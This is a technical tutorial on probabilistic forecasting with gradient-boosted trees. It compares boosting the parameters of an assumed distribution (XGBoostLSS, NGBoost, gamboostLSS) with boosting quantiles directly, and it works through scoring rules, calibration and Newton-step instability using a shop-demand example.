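# Probabilistic forecasting with gradient boosting: fitting a distribution's parameters or fitting quantiles directly

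## Forecast distributions, scoring rules and gradient boosting

Gradient boosting is a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. Analysts use it to predict a number from a table of data, such as a product's sales or the cost of an insurance claim. It usually returns one number per case, but many decisions depend on how likely the different outcomes are. In their survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), Besher, Pathak and colleagues point out that a health authority planning hospital beds, a grid operator balancing supply and demand, and a bank exposed to rare losses all need this information. A probabilistic forecast provides it by attaching probabilities to the outcomes. Boosted trees can produce one, but only if they minimise a different quantity during training.

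### A forecast as a distribution

Suppose a shop wants to forecast tomorrow's demand for one product. Write Y for the unknown demand and x for the inputs, meaning everything relevant that the shop knows today: recent sales, the weekday, the price. The conditional distribution of Y given x is the true spread of outcomes on days with those inputs. Nobody observes it directly. A predictive distribution is a forecaster's estimate of it, and it assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Let the predictive distribution for tomorrow be normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. (Shops sell whole units, but the example treats demand as continuous.)

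The same distribution has several equivalent descriptions. The cumulative distribution function, F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | x), gives the probability that demand is at or below y. Here F(100) = 0.50 and F(120) = 0.84, so there is a 16% chance that demand exceeds 120. The density f(y) is the slope of F. It is 0.020 at 100 and 0.012 at 120, so the chance that demand lands within half a unit of 120 is about 1.2%.

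The quantile function F⁻¹ is the inverse of F. The quantile at level τ, written F⁻¹(τ), is the value that demand stays at or below with probability τ. At the 95% level it is 100 + 1.645 × 20, or about 133, so a shop that stocks 133 units will meet all demand on 19 such days out of 20. The 5% quantile is about 67, and the range from 67 to 133 is the 90% central prediction interval. In general, a central interval with coverage 1 − α runs from the quantile at level α/2 to the quantile at level 1 − α/2, leaving probability α/2 on each side.

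### From a time series to a table

Boosted trees take a table as input, so the shop first has to turn its sales history into one. Each row is one past day. The last column holds that day's demand, and the other columns hold inputs the shop knew beforehand. These are lagged values (demand a fixed number of days earlier) and calendar features, such as the weekday or a holiday flag. Four invented rows show the pattern.

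| Weekday | Demand 1 day before | Demand 7 days before | Holiday | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 97 | 88 | no | 82 |
| Tuesday | 82 | 93 | no | 92 |
| Wednesday | 92 | 99 | yes | 130 |
| Thursday | 130 | 102 | no | 96 |

Each lag must be at least as long as the forecast horizon. A forecast made a week ahead cannot use demand from the day before the target date, because that demand is not yet known when the forecast is made.

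Once the table is built, the algorithm does not use the order of its rows. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, observe that algorithms built for independent observations can be applied directly to forecasting and often do well, even though they make no use of dependence over time. The lag columns restore some of that dependence. In the M5 forecasting competition on retail sales, tree-based models ranked near the top in both tracks, one for point forecasts and one for forecasts of nine quantiles.

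### Boosting one output, step by step

Training needs a loss, a function that measures how bad a prediction ŷ is when the outcome is y. This example uses half the squared error, ½(y − ŷ)², and the four rows above.

The procedure starts by predicting the same constant for every row, chosen to give the smallest total loss. For squared error, that constant is the mean, which is 100 here.

Next it computes the gradient g (the first derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction) and the Hessian h (the second derivative) for each row. For half the squared error, g = ŷ − y and h = 1. The four gradients are +18, +8, −30 and +4. A positive gradient means that lowering the prediction would reduce the loss.

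A tree then sorts the rows into groups, called leaves, by yes-or-no tests on the input columns, and adds one value w to the prediction of every row in a leaf. To choose the value, Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper behind one of the most widely used boosting libraries, replace the loss by its second-order approximation around the current prediction. Write G and H for the sums of the gradients and Hessians in a leaf. Adding w then changes the objective by Gw + ½(H + λ)w², where λ is a penalty on large values. This is a parabola in w, and its lowest point is at

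w = −G / (H + λ).

With that choice the objective drops by ½G²/(H + λ), which also gives a way to grade the tests. A split into a left and a right group is worth

½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ,

where γ is a fixed charge for each extra leaf. The algorithm tries candidate splits on every column, keeps the best, and repeats inside each new group.

In this example, λ and γ are zero. Splitting on the holiday flag gives a gradient sum of −30 for the one holiday row and +30 for the three ordinary rows, so the gain is ½(900/1 + 900/3) = 600. Splitting on demand seven days earlier, with a threshold between 93 and 99, gives gradient sums of +26 for two rows and −26 for the other two, so the gain is 338. The holiday split is better, and its leaf values are +30 for the holiday and −10 for the ordinary days.

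The model adds only a fraction of those values. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for the holiday rises from 100 to 103, and the prediction for the other three days falls to 99. The gradients are now +17, +7, −27 and +3. A second tree is fitted to them, and the process repeats, usually for hundreds of rounds. The final prediction is the starting constant plus the scaled leaf value from each tree.

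Small steps leave room for later trees to correct earlier ones, but they do not determine when to stop. With four rows, the model would soon reproduce the training data and fail to predict anything else. Chevalier and Côté (2025), in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, advise choosing the number of rounds and the depth of the trees by the error on observations outside the training set, since a low training loss is not evidence of good forecasts. They also describe the older form of the algorithm, developed by the statistician Jerome Friedman, which grows each tree on the gradients alone, then searches within each leaf for the constant that most reduces the actual loss. The two forms give the same leaf values for squared error with no penalty, but can differ for other losses.

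### Why squared error yields only a mean

This procedure did not estimate a standard deviation because minimizing squared error does not require one. If demand on days with inputs x has mean m and variance v, the expected squared error of a prediction ŷ is v + (m − ŷ)². This is smallest at ŷ = m, whatever the value of v. If mean demand is 100, the best prediction is therefore 100 whether the standard deviation is 5 or 40.

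One way to add a spread after training is to compute the standard deviation of the finished model's errors and put a normal curve of that width around every prediction. This gives a full distribution for each day, but Chevalier and Côté note that it assumes the spread does not vary with x. Similarly, März and Kneib (2022), in *Distributional Gradient Boosting Machines*, note that minimising squared error is equivalent to assuming a normal distribution with constant variance. If the errors had a standard deviation of 20 overall, the shop would get a 90% interval 66 units wide on both a quiet Monday and a holiday. To learn how the spread depends on the inputs, training needs a loss whose minimum depends on more than the mean.

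### Scoring rules

A scoring rule supplies such a loss. It assigns a number to a forecast distribution and the outcome that followed, and in the convention used below, smaller is better. The rule is proper if, when outcomes come from a distribution Q, no other forecast has a lower expected score than Q. It is strictly proper if Q alone reaches the minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe strictly proper rules as doing for the conditional distribution what squared error does for the conditional mean. The same rule can be used both to train a model and to evaluate its forecasts.

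Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a natural reward, the density a forecast gave to the outcome, is improper. In the demand example, a forecaster who believes demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20 earns 0.014 on average by reporting that distribution. The same forecaster earns 0.019 by reporting a uniform distribution between 90 and 110, although they expect demand to fall outside that range on 62% of days.

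Taking the logarithm repairs the fault. The log score is

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y),

and it is strictly proper. Averaged over a training set it is the negative log-likelihood per observation, so minimising it is the classical method of maximum likelihood. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ it equals log σ + ½ log 2π + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The first term rises with σ and the last falls, and the balance between them is what lets the data determine the spread. Hold σ fixed and only the squared error is left to vary.

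The log score depends on the forecast only through its density at the outcome, so probability placed near the outcome but not on it does not improve the score. The score also requires a density, which is awkward for a product that sells nothing on many days. If outcomes can take only certain values, a forecaster can lower the score artificially by placing narrow spikes of density on those values, a problem that arose in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty.

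For a forecast that consists of a single quantile, the appropriate loss is the pinball loss. For a quantile forecast q at level τ it is

PL(τ; q, y) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

If the 95% quantile forecast is 133 and demand turns out to be 143, the forecast is 10 too low and the pinball loss is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If demand is 113, the forecast is 20 too high, but the loss is only 0.05 × 20 = 1. This asymmetry pushes the best forecast up into the tail. For each small unit added to the forecast q, the loss changes by 1 − τ when demand is below q and by −τ when it is above, so the expected loss changes by F(q) − τ. With τ = 0.95, raising the forecast reduces the expected loss until F(q) reaches 0.95 and increases it after that. The minimum is therefore at the true quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. Different distributions can share the same quantile, so as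 a score for full distributions, the pinball loss at a single quantile level is proper but not strictly proper.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole distribution without needing a density:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. It measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the step function that would have been a perfect forecast. It comes in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number it reduces to the absolute error, so it can compare probabilistic and ordinary forecasts on one scale. Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form for the normal distribution, which makes a comparison possible between two forecasts with the same mean, 100, but standard deviations of 20 and 10.

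| | Log score, s.d. 20 | Log score, s.d. 10 | CRPS, s.d. 20 | CRPS, s.d. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is 100 | 3.91 | 3.22 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Demand is 140 | 5.91 | 11.22 | 29.1 | 34.4 |
| Average, if the true s.d. is 20 | 4.41 | 5.22 | 11.3 | 12.2 |

Both scores are better for the narrow forecast on a day when it happens to be right, but better for the honest one on average. They penalise the miss at 140 differently, because far from the centre of a normal forecast the log score grows with the square of the distance and the CRPS only in proportion to it. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that when every candidate forecast is somewhat wrong, as is usual, different proper scores can rank them differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to depend on what the forecast is for.

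The CRPS and the pinball loss are closely related:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ PL(τ; F⁻¹(τ), y) dτ.

The CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels τ. The pinball loss at level τ is the area of a strip between the quantile and the outcome, with height τ if the quantile is too low and 1 − τ if it is too high. A point z below the outcome is covered by the strips for levels from 0 to F(z), whose heights integrate to ½F(z)². A point z above the outcome is covered by the strips for levels from F(z) to 1, whose heights integrate to ½(1 − F(z))². Integrating over all z gives half the CRPS. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) contains a formal proof.

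In practice, forecasters average the pinball loss over a finite grid of levels, as *CRPS Learning* (2021) describes. If demand is 120, the exact CRPS of the example forecast is 12.0. Doubling the average pinball loss over the nine levels 10%, 20% and so on to 90% gives 13.3, which is higher because the grid leaves out the extreme levels, where the losses are small. Using the 99 percentiles gives about 12.2. These approximations are comparable only if they use the same grid.

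### Calibration, sharpness and intervals

A score is a single number, so a forecaster who wants to know what went wrong needs to look at calibration and sharpness separately. Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Gneiting and Raftery state the goal as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration alone is not enough, because a shop that issued the distribution of all its past demand every day would be well calibrated in the long run but would learn nothing specific about tomorrow. Weather forecasts often have the opposite problem and are too narrow to be calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific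 Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather model. The typical error of the average run was 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread among the runs was only 2.13.

For intervals the usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. If the true standard deviation of demand is 20 and the shop's forecasts use 10, its 90% intervals run from 84 to 116 and contain demand on only 59% of days. Coverage has an obvious weakness as a target, since very wide intervals on some days can make up for very narrow ones on others. The interval score combines it with width. For a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α,

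IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)·1{y < l} + (2/α)(y − u)·1{y > u}.

For the interval from 67 to 133, with α = 0.1, the interval score is the width, 66, when demand is 113, and 66 + 20 × 10 = 266 when demand is 143. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two endpoints. For demand of 143, these losses are 3.8 and 9.5, which gives 20 × 13.3 = 266. Some papers drop the factor 2/α. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), for example, defines the interval score as the plain sum. Dropping the factor doesn't change rankings at a given α, but it makes published values for a 90% interval differ by a factor of 20.

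In a simulation that shows what the score adds, Gneiting and Raftery generated 100,000 forecasts for a process whose variance changes from step to step and compared three kinds of 95% interval. All three covered very close to 95% of the outcomes.

| 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the true conditional distribution | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
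| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The interval score ranks the true conditional quantiles first. The last row would look best on coverage and width alone, but its intervals shrink to a single point when the process is most volatile and miss the outcome then.

The probability integral transform (PIT) tests calibration at all levels, while coverage tests it at only two. The PIT is F(y), the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, which in the example is 0.74 for demand of 113 and 0.98 for 143. If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values collected over many days spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that are too narrow produce too many values near 0 and 1, giving a U-shaped histogram. Forecasts that are too wide produce too many values in the middle, and a consistent bias tilts the histogram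 to one side. For the shop that uses a standard deviation of 10 when the true value is 20, 41% of PIT values fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, where only 10% should.

### The two methods

Boosting can use these losses to learn uncertainty in two ways. Parametric boosting assumes a family of distributions, such as the normal, and learns the distributional parameters as functions of the inputs. It usually minimises the log score and needs an ensemble of trees for each parameter, so it boosts several outputs at once. For tomorrow's demand it would return a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the normal formula would then give a 95% quantile of 133. Quantile boosting assumes no family. The forecaster chooses levels, for example 5%, 50% and 95%, and boosting minimises the pinball loss at each one, adjusting the leaf values because that loss has no useful Hessian. For the same day it would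 return 67, 100 and 133 directly.

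## Boosting the parameters of an assumed distribution

Parametric boosting began in statistics. In 2005 Robert Rigby and Mikis Stasinopoulos proposed generalized additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS), which give every distributional parameter a regression formula of its own. In the original version, as März and Kneib describe it, the outcome follows a distribution with up to four parameters: often a location, a scale, and two more for skewness and the weight of the tails. The formula for parameter number k is

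g_k(θ_k) = f_k(x),

where θ_k is the parameter, g_k is a link function that keeps it within its allowed range, and f_k is a sum of linear terms and smooth curves in the inputs x. A shop could let the mean of its demand depend on the weekday and the standard deviation on the price.

Boosted versions followed within a few years. The R package gamboostLSS reached its first development version in July 2010, according to its change log on CRAN, the main archive of R software (*News for Package 'gamboostLSS'*, 2026). The package builds each parameter's formula in small steps, changing only the term that improves the fit most at each step. Inputs that are never chosen stay out of the model, so training also selects variables.

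März (2019), in *XGBoostLSS*, replaced those terms with XGBoost's trees. GAMLSS estimation needs the first and second derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to each parameter, and XGBoost needs the first and second derivatives of whatever loss it minimises, so the negative log-likelihood can serve as XGBoost's loss with the rest of the library unchanged. März, who wrote the package, recommends it for large datasets and expects the older GAMLSS software to do well on small and medium ones. LightGBMLSS, which dates to January 2022 according to PyPI's *LightGBMLSS* page, does the same with the boosting library LightGBM. NGBoost, from a machine-learning group at Stanford, also grows trees for each parameter but follows the natural gradient, which rescales each step by how much it changes the distribution.

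Developers have kept releasing new versions. CRAN dates gamboostLSS 2.2-0 to January 2026. GitPedia's *XGBoostLSS*, a copy of the project's own page, dates version 0.6.1 to December 2025. Anaconda's *ngboost* dates NGBoost 0.5.10 to March 2026. Version 0.5.11 then let users choose a different kind of tree for each parameter, according to the notes in NewReleases' *github stanfordmlgroup/ngboost v0.5.11*.

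### Family, links and starting values

A forecaster first chooses a family of distributions. The shop example uses the normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation s. To help with the choice, XGBoostLSS has a function that fits each candidate family to the outcomes alone and ranks the families by log score. The function is described in the *API references* of StatMixedML, the project behind XGBoostLSS and LightGBMLSS. The ranking is only a rough guide, because demand pooled over all days can look skewed even if it is normal on days with the same inputs.

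Link functions keep each parameter within its valid range. A boosted model sums leaf values, and the sum can be any number. That suits a mean, but a standard deviation must be positive, so the trees predict η = log s and the model computes s = exp(η). With this link, effects on the spread multiply, so a leaf value of 0.1 raises s by about 10.5%, whether s is 5 or 50. StatMixedML also offers the softplus function, s = log(1 + exp(η)), which is nearly linear for large η, so a leaf value of 0.1 adds only about 0.1 to a standard deviation of 20. For a probability, the usual choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−η)), which stays between 0 and 1.

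Boosting can start, as before, from the constants that give the lowest total loss. For the normal family, these are the mean and standard deviation of the outcomes. For the four demands in the earlier table (82, 92, 130 and 96), they are 100 and 18.1.

Packages now differ on whether they compute starting constants by default. Good constants can speed up training, but LightGBMLSS users reported that with them, cross-validation, which tests the model on held-out parts of the data, stopped training too early. Version 0.6.0 turned the step off by default, according to NewReleases' *github StatMixedML/LightGBMLSS v0.6.0*. The Python library skpro, which provides its own interface to XGBoostLSS, leaves it on.

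### Derivatives for the normal family

Write r = y − μ for the outcome minus the current mean. With s = exp(η), the normal log score from the previous section becomes

ℓ = ½ log 2π + η + ½ r² exp(−2η).

The derivative with respect to μ is −r/s², because r falls by one unit when μ rises by one unit, and the second derivative is 1/s². The derivative with respect to η is 1 − r² exp(−2η), which equals 1 − r²/s², and the second derivative is 2r²/s².

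| Parameter | Gradient | Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | −r/s² | 1/s² |
| Log standard deviation η | 1 − r²/s² | 2r²/s² |

The gradient for η is zero when the outcome lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean. An outcome farther away makes the gradient negative, which increases the spread, and a closer one decreases it. Over a whole leaf, the gradients sum to zero when s² equals the average squared distance from the mean.

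The Hessian for μ also changes how the model learns the mean. With no penalty, the leaf value −G/H is an average of the residuals r with weights 1/s², so days with a larger predicted s count for less. Suppose a leaf holds one day with s = 10 and r = +10, and another with s = 40 and r = −30. Training on squared error would lower the prediction for both by 10. Training on the normal log score would raise it by 7.6, because the first day has sixteen times the weight of the second.

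XGBoostLSS computes the derivatives with PyTorch, which differentiates formulas automatically, so a new distribution family needs little more than its log density. Users can also train many of the families on the CRPS, but the package then sets every Hessian to 1, which discards curvature information.

### One leaf with three days

Suppose a leaf contains three days with demands of 90, 110 and 130, and the current forecast for each day has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. To keep the example short, we assume the trees for the mean and the log standard deviation both group these three days together.

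| Demand | r | Gradient, μ | Hessian, μ | Gradient, η | Hessian, η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | +0.025 | 0.0025 | +0.75 | 0.5 |
| 110 | +10 | −0.025 | 0.0025 | +0.75 | 0.5 |
| 130 | +30 | −0.075 | 0.0025 | −1.25 | 4.5 |
| Sum | | −0.075 | 0.0075 | +0.25 | 5.5 |

With no penalty, the leaf value for the mean is 0.075/0.0075 = +10, which is the average residual because all three days have the same s. The leaf value for η is −0.25/5.5, or about −0.045. With a learning rate of 0.1, the mean moves from 100 to 101 and η falls by 0.0045, which lowers the standard deviation from 20 to 20 × exp(−0.0045) = 19.91.

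The step for the spread is small because the gradients for η use the current mean of 100, and the three demands are widely scattered around that value. Around their own average of 110, their standard deviation is only 16.3, well below 20. As the mean approaches 110, the residuals shrink and the steps for η grow. If the same leaf appeared in every round, the forecast would have a mean of 106.5 and a standard deviation of 18.2 after ten rounds, and 108.8 and 17.0 after twenty.

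The penalty λ on large leaf values matters far more here than it did for squared error. The Hessians for the mean are in units of 1/demand², so they are tiny when demand is around 100. With λ = 1, the leaf value for the mean would be 0.075/1.0075, or 0.07 instead of 10, while the value for η would change only from −0.045 to −0.038. Dividing all demands by 20 before training removes most of the distortion, because the same penalty then gives a step worth 7.5 units of demand. StatMixedML suggests standardising the outcome when its range differs greatly from that of the derivatives, but adds that this is not always advisable.

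In practice the two trees need not group the days the same way, since each one chooses its own splits. Suppose two ordinary days had demands of 85 and 115 and two promotion days had demands of 70 and 130, again with a forecast of 100 and 20. The residuals in each pair cancel, so for the mean a split on the promotion flag has a gain of exactly zero. For η, the gradients sum to +0.875 on the ordinary days and −2.5 on the promotion days, and the Hessians sum to 2.25 and 9. The gain formula from the previous section then gives

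½ [0.875²/2.25 + 2.5²/9 − 1.625²/11.25] = 0.40.

The tree for the spread can therefore use this split, even though the split doesn't help the tree for the mean. Its leaf values are −0.39 for ordinary days and +0.28 for promotions. After the learning rate is applied, the standard deviations are 19.2 and 20.6, and later rounds move them towards 15 and 30.

### Counts, positive amounts and many zeros

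Switching to another family changes the density, the links and the derivatives, but not the tree-growing procedure. The table shows how four families could represent demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, using XGBoostLSS's parameterization.

| Family | Possible outcomes | Parameters | Typical functions from score to parameter | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | any number | mean, standard deviation | none, exponential | 100, 20 |
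| Negative binomial | 0, 1, 2, … | total count, probability | exponential, sigmoid | 33.3, 0.75 |
| Gamma | positive numbers | concentration, rate | exponential for both | 25, 0.25 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 0, 1, 2, … with extra zeros | total count, probability, gate | exponential, sigmoid, sigmoid | 33.3, 0.75, gate near 0 |

The simplest family for counts is the Poisson, which has one parameter. Its variance equals its mean, so a mean of 100 gives a standard deviation of 10. The negative binomial can have a larger variance. Chevalier and Côté, who model insurance claims, write it with mean μ and variance μ + μ²/φ, so a mean of 100 and φ = 33.3 give the required variance of 400. They call φ a dispersion parameter, but a larger φ means less dispersion, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as φ grows. With a log link on the mean, the gradient is φ(μ − y)/(μ + φ), which is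 −7.5 for a day with demand of 130.

The gamma family suits amounts that are always positive, such as sales revenue on days when the shop sells something. Chevalier and Côté use the mean μ and a shape α, so the standard deviation is μ/√α. With a log link, the gradient for the mean is α(1 − y/μ) and the Hessian is αy/μ. In the three-day leaf, with α = 25, the gradients sum to −7.5 and the Hessians to 82.5, so the leaf value is +0.091. After the leaf value is scaled by the learning rate, the mean is 100.9, close to the 101 from the normal family.

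If α stays at 25, the standard deviation is always 20% of the mean, so a day with a forecast mean of 200 gets a standard deviation of 40 before any tree for α has made a split. In the normal family, by contrast, the standard deviation would stay at 20 until its own trees changed it.

A shop also stocks products that sell nothing on many days. A zero-inflated family adds a parameter π, which StatMixedML calls the gate. With probability π the outcome is zero, and otherwise it comes from an ordinary count distribution, which may also produce a zero. If that distribution gives zero a probability p₀, then

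P(Y = 0) = π + (1 − π)p₀.

The gate has its own link and trees. For a product with a gate probability π of 0.3 and a Poisson mean of 2, the Poisson probability of zero, p₀, is 0.135, and the total probability of no sales is 0.39. When the shop sells nothing, the probability that the zero came from the gate is 0.3/0.39, or 0.76. With a sigmoid link, the gradient for the gate on such a day is 0.3 − 0.76 = −0.46, which raises π. On a day with sales, the gradient is 0.3, which lowers π.

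A continuous distribution such as the gamma cannot produce a zero, so every zero comes from the gate. StatMixedML calls this version a zero-adjusted family. The gradient for the gate becomes π − 1 on a day without sales and π on any other day, the same as when training a yes-or-no classifier. Days without sales contribute nothing to the gamma parameters. StatMixedML's *Zero-Adjusted Gamma Regression* uses 1,000 simulated people whose income rises with age from 18 to 69 and is zero at other ages. The tutorial draws possible incomes for people in a test set from the fitted model. Each person's forecast combines a probability of zero income with a distribution of positive incomes. For one person, nine of the first ten draws are zero and the tenth is about 47,000.

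### Updating the parameters together or in turn

In the three-day leaf, the steps for the mean and for η both started from the same forecast, 100 and 20, which is called simultaneous updating. XGBoostLSS and LightGBMLSS now work this way. März and Kneib explain that the software computes the gradients and Hessians for all the parameters at once and grows a separate tree for each parameter.

The 2019 version of XGBoostLSS instead trained a complete boosted model for each parameter while holding the others at their starting constants. It then went back over the parameters, using the latest values of the others, until the fit stopped improving. In the shop's data, if holidays have a mean of 130 but the model for the spread assumes a mean of 100 every day, it treats the 30 extra units as noise, and later passes have to correct the error. Chevalier and Côté's 2025 survey still describes this older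 procedure, so its statement that XGBoostLSS does not update all parameters simultaneously is out of date.

Delong, Lindholm and Zakrisson proposed a cyclic gradient boosting machine in 2023 and applied it to insurance claims. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) presents it as a generalisation of Friedman's original boosting algorithm to several parameters. The algorithm starts from the best joint constants, then updates the parameters in order in each round. For each parameter, it computes gradients at the latest values of all the parameters, including those already updated in that round. It then fits a tree and, as in Friedman's method, searches each leaf for the best constant.

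In the three-day leaf, the cyclic method first moves the mean to 101. The residuals are then −11, 9 and 29, and the best constant for η is ½ log(1043/1200) = −0.070. The standard deviation falls to 19.86 instead of 19.91. This difference hardly matters in one round with a learning rate of 0.1, and both methods move towards the same forecast for this leaf.

More importantly, each parameter has its own learning rate, tree depth and number of rounds. Once a parameter has used up its rounds, the algorithm stops updating it and continues with the others. Chevalier and Côté point out that this can prevent overfitting in one parameter while another still needs training. In the demand example, the mean may need hundreds of trees to capture weekdays, holidays and prices, whereas the spread may depend on little more than whether there is a promotion. A depth of zero gives a parameter a single leaf,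 so its value is the same for every day.

This freedom makes good settings harder to find. Ten candidate numbers of rounds for the mean and ten for the spread already give 100 combinations to compare. Zakrisson (2023), in *Cyclical Gradient Boosting*, proposed a tuning procedure along with the method and suggested that it would extend easily to algorithms such as XGBoost.

The gamboostLSS developers solved the same problem differently. *Stagewise Boosting Distributional Regression* (2024) distinguishes cyclical updates, which improve the best term for every parameter in each round, from non-cyclical updates, which improve only the single best term across all the parameters. In the three-day leaf, a full step for the mean would reduce the loss by 0.375 and a full step for η by about 0.006, so a non-cyclical round would update the mean and leave the spread unchanged. The forecaster then has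 to choose only one total number of rounds. According to CRAN's log, the package added non-cyclical updates in May 2017, which made cross-validation faster and improved variable selection.

A single tree can also fit all the parameters if each leaf holds a value for each one. The parameters then share the same splits, which works poorly for data like the promotion example, where only the spread responds to the flag. *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (2026) argues that existing libraries, which fit either separate trees or one multi-output tree per round, do not combine speed with flexibility. It proposes choosing one descent direction for all observations in each round.

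### Reading the effect on spread separately

Because each parameter has its own trees, a forecaster can examine which inputs affect the spread and which affect the mean. One way is to add up how much the splits on a given input reduced the loss across all the trees for one parameter. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* describes this measure for the cyclic method. For each parameter, XGBoostLSS offers Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies.

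März tested this on 7,000 simulated observations whose mean was always 10. One input, x, changed only the variance, which was higher when x lay between 0.3 and 0.5 or exceeded 0.7. Ten other inputs were noise. XGBoostLSS identified x as the only input that mattered for the variance, and its partial dependence plot showed the changes in the right places. On 3,000 new observations, the 90% intervals covered 89.3% of outcomes and the 60% intervals covered 60.1%. The test was favourable because März generated the data from a normal distribution, the same type of distribution the model assumed.

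März fitted the same kind of model to the rent per square metre of 2,053 flats in Munich, collected for the city's 2003 rent index. Newer flats cost more per square metre on average. The variance of rents first fell with the year of construction and then rose again for flats built from around 1980, so the year predicted their rent less precisely. Year and floor area were the most important inputs for both the mean and the variance. The fitted normal distributions also gave some flats a chance of a negative rent, and März concluded that a distribution restricted to positive values might be more reasonable.

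Such plots can mislead because the model learns the spread around its own predicted mean, so an error in the mean shows up as extra spread. In the three-day leaf, the standard deviation stayed well above 16.3 while the mean was below 110. Similarly, if the shop left the holiday flag out of the inputs, part of the holiday effect would appear as uncertainty on the days that most resembled holidays.

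The choice of parameters can also mislead. In the normal family, the trees for η change only the standard deviation. In XGBoostLSS's gamma family, the mean is the concentration divided by the rate, so if the rate stays at 0.25, an input that raises the concentration from 25 to 36 raises the mean from 100 to 144 and the standard deviation from 20 to 24. A plot of the concentration alone would mix the two effects. The forecaster can avoid this by converting each day's predicted parameters into a mean and a standard deviation and plotting those against the input.

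## Why training several parameters at once can fail, and the natural gradient

The Newton steps in the last section behaved well because demand in the example leaf varied about as much as the forecast implied. When every outcome in a leaf lies close to the forecast mean, the same formula can shrink the standard deviation almost to zero in one round. The natural gradient, which NGBoost uses, prevents this. It is less clear whether a careful Newton method also needs the natural gradient, and published tests give conflicting results.

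### A leaf close to the forecast mean

Suppose a leaf contains days with demands of 98, 100 and 102, and the current forecast for each day again has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Demand | r | Gradient, η | Hessian, η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | −2 | +0.99 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 102 | +2 | +0.99 | 0.02 |
| Sum | | +2.98 | 0.04 |

The forecast is too wide for these days, so η should fall. With no penalty, the leaf value is −2.98/0.04 = −74.5. A change of only −2.5, which takes the standard deviation from 20 to 1.6, would give the leaf its lowest log score. Even with a learning rate of 0.1, η falls by 7.45 and the standard deviation drops to 0.012. On a day with demand of 98, the log score then rises from 3.9 to about 14,800.

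The average of r²/s² in the leaf, a, is 0.0067 here. When a is this small, the average loss falls almost in a straight line as η decreases. Newton's method overshoots because it approximates the loss by a parabola, and a parabola fitted to a nearly straight line has its lowest point very far away. The true loss turns sharply upwards once the standard deviation approaches the size of the errors, but this barely affects the derivatives at a standard deviation of 20. The Newton step is (a − 1)/(2a), while the best step is ½ log a.

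The search for splits makes such leaves more likely because the gain formula greatly overestimates the benefit of isolating a few days near the mean. For this leaf, the formula gives a gain of ½ × 2.98²/0.04 = 111, although no change in η could reduce the leaf's total loss by more than 6.0.

The model also needs more than 100 rounds to bring η back up, because a Newton step can raise it by at most 0.5, or 0.05 after the learning rate. During those rounds, the 1/s² weights would make each of these three days count almost three million times as much in the trees for the mean as a day in the same leaf with a standard deviation of 20.

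### Penalties, minimum Hessians and stabilisation

With a leaf penalty of λ = 1, the step becomes −2.98/1.04 = −2.9, and once the learning rate is applied the standard deviation falls to 15.0, a good result for three days. But the penalty is fixed, while the sums grow with the number of days in the leaf. If the leaf held 300 days with the same pattern, the gradients would sum to 298 and the Hessians to 4, so the step would be −298/5 = −59.6.

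XGBoost and LightGBM also let the user set a minimum for the summed Hessian in a leaf. A minimum of 1 rules out the three-day leaf, whose sum is 0.04, so those days stay grouped with others, but it still allows the 300-day leaf. The same minimum can be far too strict for the trees that fit the mean, because each day with a standard deviation of 20 adds only 0.0025 to the sum and a leaf would need 400 such days.

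XGBoostLSS also offers gradient stabilisation, which divides each parameter's gradients and Hessians by a measure of their typical size across the training data, so that one penalty can suit several parameters. Stabilisation helps only with a penalty, because without one, dividing by constants changes every leaf value by the same factor and leaves this leaf as extreme as before relative to the others. If the rest of the data match their forecasts and the package divides by the root mean square, the step for the three days is about −180 without a penalty and −2.1 with λ = 1.

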